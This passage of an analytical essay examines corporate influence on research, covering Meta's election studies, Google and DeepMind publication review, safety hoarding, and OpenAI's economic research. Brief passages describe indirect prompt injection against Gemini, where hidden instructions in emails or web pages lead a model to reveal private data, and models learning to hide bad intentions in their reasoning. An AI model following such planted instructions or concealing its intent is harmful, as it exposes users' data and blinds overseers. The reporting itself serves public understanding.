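Even if the emergency measures caused that whole drop, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown fewer untrustworthy posts than the newest-first feed. During the experiment, the algorithmic feed had about 59 for every 100 in the newest-first feed, a gap of 41%. If the measures had been in force throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), a gap of 22%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day, so the gap would be about 32%.

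This estimate is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, and because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

The paper's authors stood by their results, which they had warned might have been different under another ranking system. Startup Daily reported that Meta told *Science* it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. The journal published an editorial about the problem, but its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, saw no need for a correction, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

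If Meta's account is right, much of the fault lies with the paper's authors, who knew that the ranking system had changed partway through the study, while reviewers and readers did not. Nobody could have learned of that change from a general warning about other ranking systems.

In a 2025 paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's measures to putting air filters on factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, because the risk of violence after a disputed election gave Meta a much better reason to act than the study did. But the measurement is off by the same amount whatever Meta's motive was.

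Preregistration could not have prevented this, because it doesn't stop the company from changing its product. Platforms keep no public record of major changes to their algorithms, and Bagchi and colleagues want them to disclose such changes. Preregistration also allows researchers to depart from their plans. Another paper from the project disclosed three dozen departures. Disclosure helps, but readers still have to judge whether each departure was innocent.

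### Two thresholds for significance

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also accuse Meta of design bias in its choice of statistical thresholds. They report that in a 2010 study, the company's researchers accepted results with p below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook was good for well-being. In the election project, people who left Facebook were less likely to report voting for Trump, but the paper did not count this result as significant, even though its p-value was 0.015.

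A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. With a threshold of 0.1, a treatment with no effect would be counted as having one in ten percent of studies. A p-value of 0.015 means that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 67, so the result would easily have met the threshold in the well-being study.

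Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report the Trump result in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They scored each participant 1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, as if 13 of every 1,000 participants had switched from Trump to Biden.

But the paper tested eight main outcomes for each of two apps, 16 in all. If leaving the apps had no effect on anything, luck would produce an average of 0.24 results this strong (16 × 0.015). There were three, including a drop in political participation on each app. So luck could account for about 8% of the results at least this strong (0.24 ÷ 3). A refined version of this calculation gave 7.6%, which the paper reports as a q-value of 0.076, above its threshold of 0.05.

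Correcting for multiple tests is right when researchers measure many outcomes and would announce any significant result, because each extra outcome is another chance of a false positive, as in the drug trials. The correction is harder to justify when researchers chose one main question in advance. It also makes real effects easier to miss, which matters more when the effect is harmful and a false alarm would do little damage.

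Allcott and colleagues had good reason to make the correction, and they committed to it on September 22, 2020, before they had any results. They also mentioned the possible drop in Trump votes in the paper's abstract, so they can hardly have been hiding it. The comparison with the well-being study is weak evidence of bias, because a different team did that study more than a decade earlier.

The criticism is stronger when applied to a company's research as a whole. If studies of benefits tend to use lax thresholds and studies of harms strict ones, readers will hear about more benefits than harms, even though each choice is defensible. A few examples can't establish this tendency, so someone would have to collect all the studies and compare them.

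A result that is "not significant" also doesn't show that there was no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump result runs from −0.046 to −0.005, which excludes zero. The paper measured the effect of about five weeks without Facebook, which might not undo changes built up over years.

### How many researchers have ties to the companies?

The election project was unusually open about Meta's role. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines how often other research has ties to industry, using 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals.

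They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A paper counted as having a tie if at least one of its authors had one.

| What they counted | Share with a tie |
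|---|---|
| Papers whose text reveals an author's tie | 20% |
| Papers with an author's tie in public records | 49% |
| Papers that declared no competing interests (227) | 42% |
| Papers handled by an academic editor (167) whose editor had a tie | 35% |
| Reviewers who agreed to be named (82) | 30% |
| Papers with a tied author, editor or reviewer (estimate) | 80% |

None of the editors' ties appeared in the published papers. Some editors with ties had also handled papers by their own recent co-authors.

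The 80% figure is the least certain. Of the 295 papers, 194 had a known tie through an author or editor. For the rest, Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that each paper had two anonymous reviewers and that these reviewers were as likely to have ties as the 82 named ones. But reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

The figure also sounds more alarming than it is, because it could be high even if no company had ever influenced a paper. If one in five people in a field had a tie and the ties were distributed at random, a paper with five authors, an editor and two reviewers would have an 83% chance of involving at least one person with a tie.

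A tie to a company is a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that a researcher is biased. Some of the ties are also remote, and a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher might honestly not consider that a competing interest in a study of Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves attribute most of the missing disclosures to lax habits rather than concealment. Agreeing with a company also does not prove that a researcher has a tie to it. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent mental health, doubts that social media explains teenagers' troubles. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), she complains that this has led to repeated accusations of taking Meta's money. She says that Meta does not fund her research.

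In their 2026 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared what tied and independent researchers studied. They sorted the papers into five topics by the works each cited. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, and about as common as expected in the other three topics, including mental health. They didn't compare what the two groups found, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking, so their results can't show bias.

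We would expect to see this if companies were funding research that draws attention away from their products by blaming users. Companies could also be choosing to fund scientists who already study users. A more ordinary explanation is that researchers can use mathematical models to study how information spreads through networks without a company's help. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

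The study probably missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The study also covers only a few prestigious journals, where ties may be more common than elsewhere. The researchers did not release their data, to avoid identifying individuals, so outsiders can't easily check the study. They disclosed their own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant that listed one of them as senior personnel, though he received none of the money.

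Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Joe Bak-Coleman told *Science* that journals should audit all the social media research they have published and correct the record where authors broke the rules, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Disclosure would help readers decide how much to trust a paper, but it would not give independent researchers any data.

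### Losing access to data

In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let researchers download large amounts of data. They cut back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and have restricted access further since. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, and X has ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

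Researchers can collect public posts without permission, but they may face legal threats. New York University's Ad Observatory faced them after collecting data from Facebook users without the company's permission. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used such data to report a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought the company. The threat of a lawsuit may make a university choose another topic, even if the researcher would win in court.

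The data that platforms officially provide can be incomplete. Companies often require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed, so a study of hate speech will undercount it. Academics who joined Social Science One waited almost two years for Facebook's data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but outsiders had nothing to check the data against.

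Bagchi and colleagues could estimate the effect of the emergency measures only because Meta had shared data on which links people viewed. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat the analysis for a later election. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers some access, and the foundation created by Meta's 2026 settlement may help with data on teenagers.

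### How good rules can favor the company

The open science movement promotes preregistration, shared data and large samples to make research easier to check. These are good practices, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies can follow them more easily than their critics can. An outsider who reanalyzes old data may be unable to preregister the study in a way skeptics accept, and a company's terms may forbid sharing the data. A company can experiment on millions of people without paying them, and journals have often waived the ethics review a university would require. Reviewers may then rate the company's study as more rigorous, partly because of restrictions the company imposed on outside researchers.

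Registered Reports, the stricter remedy from medicine, have the same weakness as preregistration, because a company that already holds the data can check the results before it proposes the study. In a current project of this kind, Meta is giving four outside teams data about teenagers but does not allow them to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams could not study this even if they followed every rule of open science.

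### The case for working with companies

Academics who refuse to work with platforms give up experiments they can't run themselves. Only Facebook could change the feeds of thousands of consenting users during the 2020 election and record what they did next. Wagner thinks most of the project's papers would have been impossible without the company's cooperation. The Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues had more than ten times as many participants as any earlier experiment of its kind that they knew of. If the academics had refused, Meta's staff could have studied the same questions alone and kept the answers private, as they did with Project Mercury.

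Even the harshest critics accept this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate universities from industry. They suggest that academics ask hard questions before they sign up, such as whether the company will see the results first and can then withdraw. Porter and Wood, in *Tackling misinformation*, would go further and let outsiders regularly run randomized experiments on the platforms without the companies' involvement. Researchers would no longer need permission, but someone would still have to protect users' privacy and decide which experiments are ethical.

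Wagner's conditions for real independence include access to raw data and some funding from outside the company. The election project's academics could refuse Meta's money because they had other resources, which researchers in poorer countries often lack. Researchers also cannot count on being invited back. Jackson reports that Meta had no such partnership for the 2024 election.

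## Google's review of papers by its own AI researchers

Meta promised the academics in its election project that it would not block their findings. A company's own researchers rarely get such a promise, and their papers have to pass review before publication. Google's review is the best documented in AI because staff described it to reporters during two disputes, in 2020 and 2025.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

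In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper was about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google was already using these models in its search engine.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that companies were building ever larger language models without asking whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Training the models used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit. The models also learned from more internet text than anyone could check, so they absorbed its prejudices. The paper also argued that a model strings words together by probability without understanding them, much like a parrot, and that readers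 who took its fluent text for thought could be badly misled.

In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the conference deadline, although the rules required two weeks' notice. He also said it ignored relevant research, such as work on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

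Reviewers often make complaints like Dean's second one, and it may have been partly right. But a reviewer who finds gaps in a paper normally asks the authors to fill them. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule. One said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021. According to its acknowledgments, some contributors had to remove their names because of their employer.

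Gebru had asked who objected to the paper and why, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would work out a date to leave. She had also sent colleagues an email that sharply criticized how the company treated women and minorities. Google refused her conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing the email. The two sides largely agree on this sequence of events, but Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation and brought the date forward.

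Gebru's departure from Google is weak evidence that technology companies detect harms and hide them, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite it for that claim. They write that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work, but the paper was not yet published, and it drew on other people's published research rather than on secret findings about Google's products. The case is better evidence of what an employee risks by fighting a review decision.

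Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own email for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google may have had a valid reason to dismiss her, but within three months it had lost both leaders of a team that studied the harms of its technology.

### The review of sensitive topics

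Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a new layer of review, which employees said had begun in June. Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on face analysis, sentiment analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The requirement also covered dozens of other subjects, including bias in Google's own services, China, Israel, the oil industry, religion, COVID-19, self-driving cars and systems that recommend content.

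Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some of this concern is reasonable, since a study that sorts people by race from their photographs could hurt someone. Getting a second opinion before such a study starts is a good idea, but a public relations team is an odd choice to provide it.

Reuters found three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light:

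| Subject of the paper | In the draft | In the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns that they can spread disinformation, discriminate and polarize; a mention of YouTube | They can promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content; no Google products |
| Translation by AI | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A softer reference |
| Private and copyrighted text that language models repeat | The finding, and a warning that it could mean breaches of copyright or European privacy law | The finding without the legal warning |

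A senior manager said to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in the first paper, but added that there was no need to hide from "the real challenges". Replacing a list of harms with a list of benefits is spin, even though the published sentence is not false, since recommendation systems can promote both accurate information and disinformation.

Google has a better case on the third paper. Computer scientists are not experts in copyright law, and the published paper still reported that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter novel, so a lawyer could draw the legal conclusion from it. But Google had an obvious interest in keeping that conclusion out of a paper that carried its name.

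Google declined to comment on the report. Dean had said earlier that month that the company was improving its review process because too many checks could become "cumbersome". He also said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Three altered papers would be less than 1.5% of those, but three is only the number that reporters found. Neither figure includes studies that researchers dropped after talking to the lawyers, or never proposed because the subject was on the list.

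In February 2021, managers promised staff a clearer process, with a questionnaire to identify risky projects, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. These changes would make review less burdensome but would not stop a reviewer from asking for a positive tone.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023. DeepMind had a reputation for open science. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former scientists and reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic could now wait six months for release, and researchers had to persuade several people before they could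 publish anything.

The main reason seems to have been competition. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which OpenAI used to build its GPT models. Helping its main rival in this way may well have made Google more careful about what it published. One current researcher told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

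Competition doesn't explain every reported decision to withhold research. DeepMind refused to release some comparisons that made its own model, Gemini, look worse than its competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers complained it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Gemini's reputation is a weaker explanation for this, since a rival's flaws should make Gemini look better. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public fight in which each company exposed the other's weaknesses.

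According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind answered that the rules tell researchers early what they will be able to publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind does not block papers about security flaws but gives the affected company time to fix them before publication. But a company could publish hundreds of papers a year and still hold back the few that embarrass it.

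### Trade secrets or reputation?

Most people accept that a company may keep its designs secret, but keeping quiet about how badly a product performs is much harder to defend. Refusing to publish a paper can serve both purposes, and so can delaying it by six months. By then, rivals may have discovered the same technique, and the company may have replaced the model that did badly.

Reviewers who care only about protecting secrets can still approve flattering papers more often than unflattering ones. Suppose they approve 90% of papers that contain no secrets and 40% of papers that contain some. If 20 of 100 papers that flatter the product contain secrets, the reviewers approve 80 (72 + 8). Explaining a failure often means describing how the model works, so suppose that 60 of 100 unflattering papers contain secrets. The reviewers then approve only 60 (36 + 24). An outsider who saw only these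 totals would wrongly suspect the company of protecting its reputation.

A fairer test of Google's motives uses only papers that would not help a rival. Comparisons of Gemini with GPT-4 are a good example, because anyone can pay for access to both models and run the same tests. Google publishes such comparisons itself when it releases a new model, and they tend to favor Gemini. If it blocked sound comparisons that favored GPT-4, it was protecting its reputation. The evidence that it did so consists of a few anonymous accounts, and outsiders can't check whether the blocked papers were sound.

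The changes that Reuters described in 2020 removed references to harms, product names and legal risks. Reviewers trying to protect trade secrets would have cut details of the design or the training data. Google also already had a standard review that checked papers for trade secrets, and the sensitive-topics review was an additional check. So the case that Google was protecting its reputation is considerably stronger for 2020 than for 2025.

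An auditor with access to the review files could settle much of this if the files showed what each paper found, what the reviewers asked for and why, and whether the paper was published. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only the approval rates. But the files would not include papers that researchers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

### The ban on criticizing Google

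In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that many DeepMind employees had signed a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a discussion group that staff formed about the clause, in which dozens took part. One employee argued that leaks and criticism by staff are often the only way the public learns about the harms of AI.

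A confidentiality agreement is enough to protect trade secrets. A ban on criticism also protects the company's reputation, because it covers opinions and facts that would be useless to a competitor.

Google replied that it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and does not plan to enforce the clause against people who have left. It has started leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that an executive has since given UK staff the same assurance about former employees. Sofia Liguori, the engineer in that article, had spoken out despite the clause. Her complaint concerned Google's contracts with Israel and the US military, so her case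 doesn't show that Google was hiding safety research.

The assurance is welcome, but deleting the clause would be better, because a researcher thinking of criticizing one of the world's richest companies has to consider whether the next executive will keep the promise.

Google has also brought its AI researchers closer to the rest of the company. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind for the part of Google that handles public policy and lobbying. Some staff worried that the move would make the team less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. In 2020 researchers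 had to consult the policy staff about sensitive work, but this team will now belong to the same organization as the lobbyists. No public evidence yet shows that the move has changed a finding.

### Keeping safety methods from rivals

A company might also withhold favorable findings. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping a useful safety method private to gain an advantage. For example, if one company learns how to stop its models from cheating on tasks, its product becomes more reliable, and business customers will pay for that. Publishing the method would give competitors the same benefit. A company might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

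Hoarding mostly harms other companies' customers, who use models that are less safe than they could be. Outside scientists also waste time on problems that somebody has already solved. Looking for buried bad results would not detect hoarding, because the hidden results are favorable.

The best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. In 2025 Sandhaus and colleagues published interviews with twelve employees of companies in the industry who worked with data on crashes and other dangerous events. They saw safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their company an edge. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one who called the data "the new gold", because the first company to find a solution would be the first to reach the market. Another found it crazy that so many self-driving cars were collecting the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area.

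Twelve interviews can show that the motive exists, but not how common it is or how many crashes it causes. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Self-driving car companies usually have to demonstrate safety before they can operate, so knowing how to make a car safe is worth more to them. Crash data are also expensive to collect, whereas a rival could copy some AI safety methods after reading a short paper. AI methods are therefore easier to share, but publishing them also gives rivals more of what they need to use them.

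The evidence for AI companies is much thinner. Staff at several of them, including OpenAI, have said that some safety work stays private, but their statements don't show why. The most relevant account in the essay comes from an Anthropic employee, who said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost. According to the essay, Anthropic apparently still weighed that cost case by case, though it leaned toward publishing. None of the accounts identifies a safety method that a company hid to stay ahead of competitors.

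One reader of the essay pointed out that companies should have little motive to hoard methods for reducing the worst risks. If an AI system caused a global catastrophe, everyone would suffer, whichever company they had bought from. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to cause one, so a company gains little by keeping the method to itself. Companies are more likely to hoard safety methods that also make a model more useful, and many do. For example, techniques for supervising a model on tasks that people can't easily check would make it safer and also help to train a better one.

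Companies took a small step toward sharing in March 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities in advanced AI. From what is public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with them.

### Critical work that DeepMind does publish

In the same week as the *Financial Times* report, DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of more than 100 pages on how AI as capable as people could cause severe harm. Much of it deals with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of DeepMind's rival Anthropic, praised DeepMind in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), for being honest about the problem.

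Two publications from 2025 about specific failures are better evidence of openness than a general warning. In one, from March, DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, reported that a popular technique it had invested in had done poorly on practical tasks and that it would give the technique lower priority. Companies have little commercial reason to publish such failures, and the report probably saved other researchers months of work.

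In May DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it will follow them, for example by revealing private information. The paper described successful attacks on Gemini and reported that several defenses failed once attackers adapted to them. A company worried only about its image would withhold such results, but the paper could also report that further training had made a newer Gemini model harder to attack. A better test of DeepMind's rules would be whether it would publish a serious flaw in a current model that it did not yet know how to fix, although it might have a good security reason to wait.

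In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners also offered $10 million to outside researchers for work on the safety of interacting groups of AI agents. Whether such grants make the field more independent depends on who chooses the recipients and whether a scientist who finds something wrong with Gemini can expect another grant.

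## OpenAI's research on economic harm, and what its staff may say

The best-documented dispute over publication at OpenAI concerns job losses, a harm that AI could cause by working well, whereas Google's reviewers worried about papers on the flaws of its technology. OpenAI sells businesses a tool that saves labor, and evidence that the tool destroys jobs would give governments a reason to tax or restrict it. But a forecast of mass unemployment can also help OpenAI sell the tool, because it implies that employers would need fewer workers.

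### The WIRED report

In December 2025 WIRED, citing four unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the sources said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

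One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish good research there. In a farewell message, he told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He declined to comment to WIRED. He moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

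Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but should also "build the solutions" because it puts AI into the world. This principle is sensible for a company but a poor way to decide what a research team may publish, because the public most needs to hear about a problem when nobody has a solution.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024. He also said the team studies disruptions as well as benefits. Even if that is true, a larger team can still withhold its most negative findings. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job includes persuading governments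 to treat OpenAI favorably.

The memo and the farewell message are better evidence than the anonymous accounts because they date from the time of the events. They show that managers and researchers disagreed about the team's purpose, but not that OpenAI blocked a sound study. None of these accounts identifies such a study, and the four sources may have been describing the same one or two arguments. As with Google's blocked papers, outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the unpublished studies and the reviewers' decisions.

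### What OpenAI published before and after

OpenAI once published alarming work on jobs. In 2023 its researchers co-wrote a well-known paper on how many tasks language models could affect. The paper counted tasks that AI could help people do faster as well as tasks it could automate, so Quartz overstated the finding when it reported that AI would automate at least 10% of the tasks of 80% of American workers.

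The findings OpenAI promoted in late 2025 were more favorable to the company. They included a paper on how people use ChatGPT, which Nextgov covered in *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), and a report that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

In April 2026, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which contained plenty of bad news. The report sorted 921 occupations by how much of the work AI can do, whether the job still needs a person, and whether customers would buy more if the price fell. OpenAI also published a shorter summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), under "Global Affairs".

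| Share of US jobs | Full report | Summary | Unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Higher short-term automation risk | Relatively high automation risk | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| 24% | May see declining employment | Likely to reorganize "rather than disappear" | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| 12% | Could grow because of AI | Could grow with AI | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| 46% | Less change in the short term | Less immediate change | 4.5% to 5.1% |

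The first two groups contain 42% of jobs, or about 62 million. Richmond stresses that the categories are "not job-loss forecasts", but a company determined to hide bad economic news would hardly have published them. However, the report came out four months after WIRED's article, so it can't show what OpenAI would have published without the bad press.

The summary is a mild example of spin. For the second group, the full report says that employment may decline, while the summary says only that AI could reduce the labor needed "for some activities". This matters because many more people read summaries than reports. Morningstar presented the study as OpenAI's economists challenging gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs at higher risk.

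The report's method also left room for design bias. Whether AI destroys jobs in an occupation depends heavily on elasticity, or how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 10% more and the price falls by about 10%. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 5% more, so employers need about 4.5% fewer workers (1.05 ÷ 1.10). With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 15% more, and employers need about 4.5% more workers.

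Economists don't have good measurements of these elasticities for 900 occupations, so Richmond asked OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, to estimate them. Slightly higher estimates would have moved jobs from the shrinking groups to the growing one. But Richmond acknowledges this weakness, and in one of the report's checks, the model's estimate for teachers was 0.3 to 0.45, whereas a study in Wisconsin found 0.72. If the model was wrong about teachers, its error made the report too pessimistic.

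The unemployment figures are more reassuring, since unemployment rose most in the jobs that AI should affect least. Independent researchers have found much the same. An October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Brookings warns that all such early findings are weak signals. Richmond's report classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one aren't in any group, and OpenAI concedes in its summary that entry-level hiring may be among the first areas to suffer.

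OpenAI gave its later reports optimistic titles. It called a European version of the framework *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*, and a September report on people doing tasks outside their usual roles *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, highlighted "larger budgets" for AI-related projects. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). On hourly contracts, AI-related jobs took about 41% more hours. Clients were mostly buying more work, not paying better rates. OpenAI's page mentions the extra work, but a freelancer who read only the headline might expect higher hourly pay.

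Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has been blunter about possible job losses. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point. They thank Cunningham for his comments. Anthropic has its own reasons to talk about disruption. The paper shows that an AI company can publish such an estimate, but not that OpenAI had a similar one and hid it.

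The complaint that OpenAI no longer publishes bad economic news has therefore been false since at least April 2026. A weaker complaint, that it prefers good news and softens the rest, fits the titles and the summary fairly well.

### The terms for outside economists

In June 2026 OpenAI started the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside economists money and data. By August it had chosen 14 projects, led by researchers at Columbia, Berkeley, Yale and elsewhere. OpenAI lists the researchers on its website. The questions it invited include which jobs AI is displacing, who is not benefiting, and whether AI concentrates market power. OpenAI deserves credit for asking these questions, which are awkward for the company.

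Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026), each project receives a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The economists sign a confidentiality agreement and get data on how people use OpenAI's products, but not the conversations themselves. They keep independence in design and analysis, but must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's team and publish through an agreed "review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

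Checking for privacy is necessary, but a review for "context" could cover almost anything. A reviewer might reasonably ask an author to mention that unemployment has other causes, or might keep requesting additions until they obscure the finding. The published terms don't specify who decides when they disagree. In Meta's election project, by contrast, the academics had the final say over the text. The Exchange also requires only one written output, which can be a memo, so a project could meet its obligations without the public learning anything. The contracts may be clearer, since OpenAI calls the published terms preliminary.

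Economists who don't want to sign anything can use figures that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes the figures, which show how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work. Anyone can download them and publish without asking permission. But they cover what people do with ChatGPT, so economists would need other data to find out whether those people kept their jobs.

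### Conflicting accounts of safety research

Current and former staff also disagree about how freely OpenAI publishes research on extreme risks, such as AI causing human extinction. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several accounts. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met pushback on work that drew attention to such risks "in a few different projects and contexts". Leo Gao, who was an OpenAI researcher when he commented, said the company publishes most of its research on these risks. He later added that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure and that the average colleague might have a different experience.

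Both men could be right. Gao was counting completed research, while Adler was describing what it was like to try to publish. If pushback leads a researcher to drop a project early, the project never counts as unpublished research, so the share that OpenAI publishes stays high.

Another former employee, Calvin French-Owen, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. This need not contradict Gao, because French-Owen was including practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm, which he said received more attention than extreme risks. For example, if OpenAI published 10% of 80 practical projects and 75% of 20 projects on extreme risks, it would publish most of its research on extreme risks (15 of 20) but only 23 of the 100 projects overall.

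The most specific complaint came from a former policy researcher, who said that approval had taken more and more steps over the years and that it was "much harder" to publish a policy problem without also publishing a solution. This account is anonymous and came before WIRED's article, yet it closely matches what Kwon told the economists. Such a rule would most harm research on the worst problems, which are the least likely to have a solution ready.

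OpenAI has nonetheless published some unwelcome safety findings. In 2025 it warned that developers who penalize a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning may teach it to hide them. OpenAI had no complete solution, but the warning was useful to every company that trains such models.

### Why Miles Brundage left

Miles Brundage led the team that advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AI as capable as people. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Brundage explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important.

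This is a milder charge than censorship. A paper by a famous company's policy chief can look like the company's official position, so lawyers and lobbyists will want to read it first. But each added reviewer can object, so together they can stop many papers even if none of them is strict.

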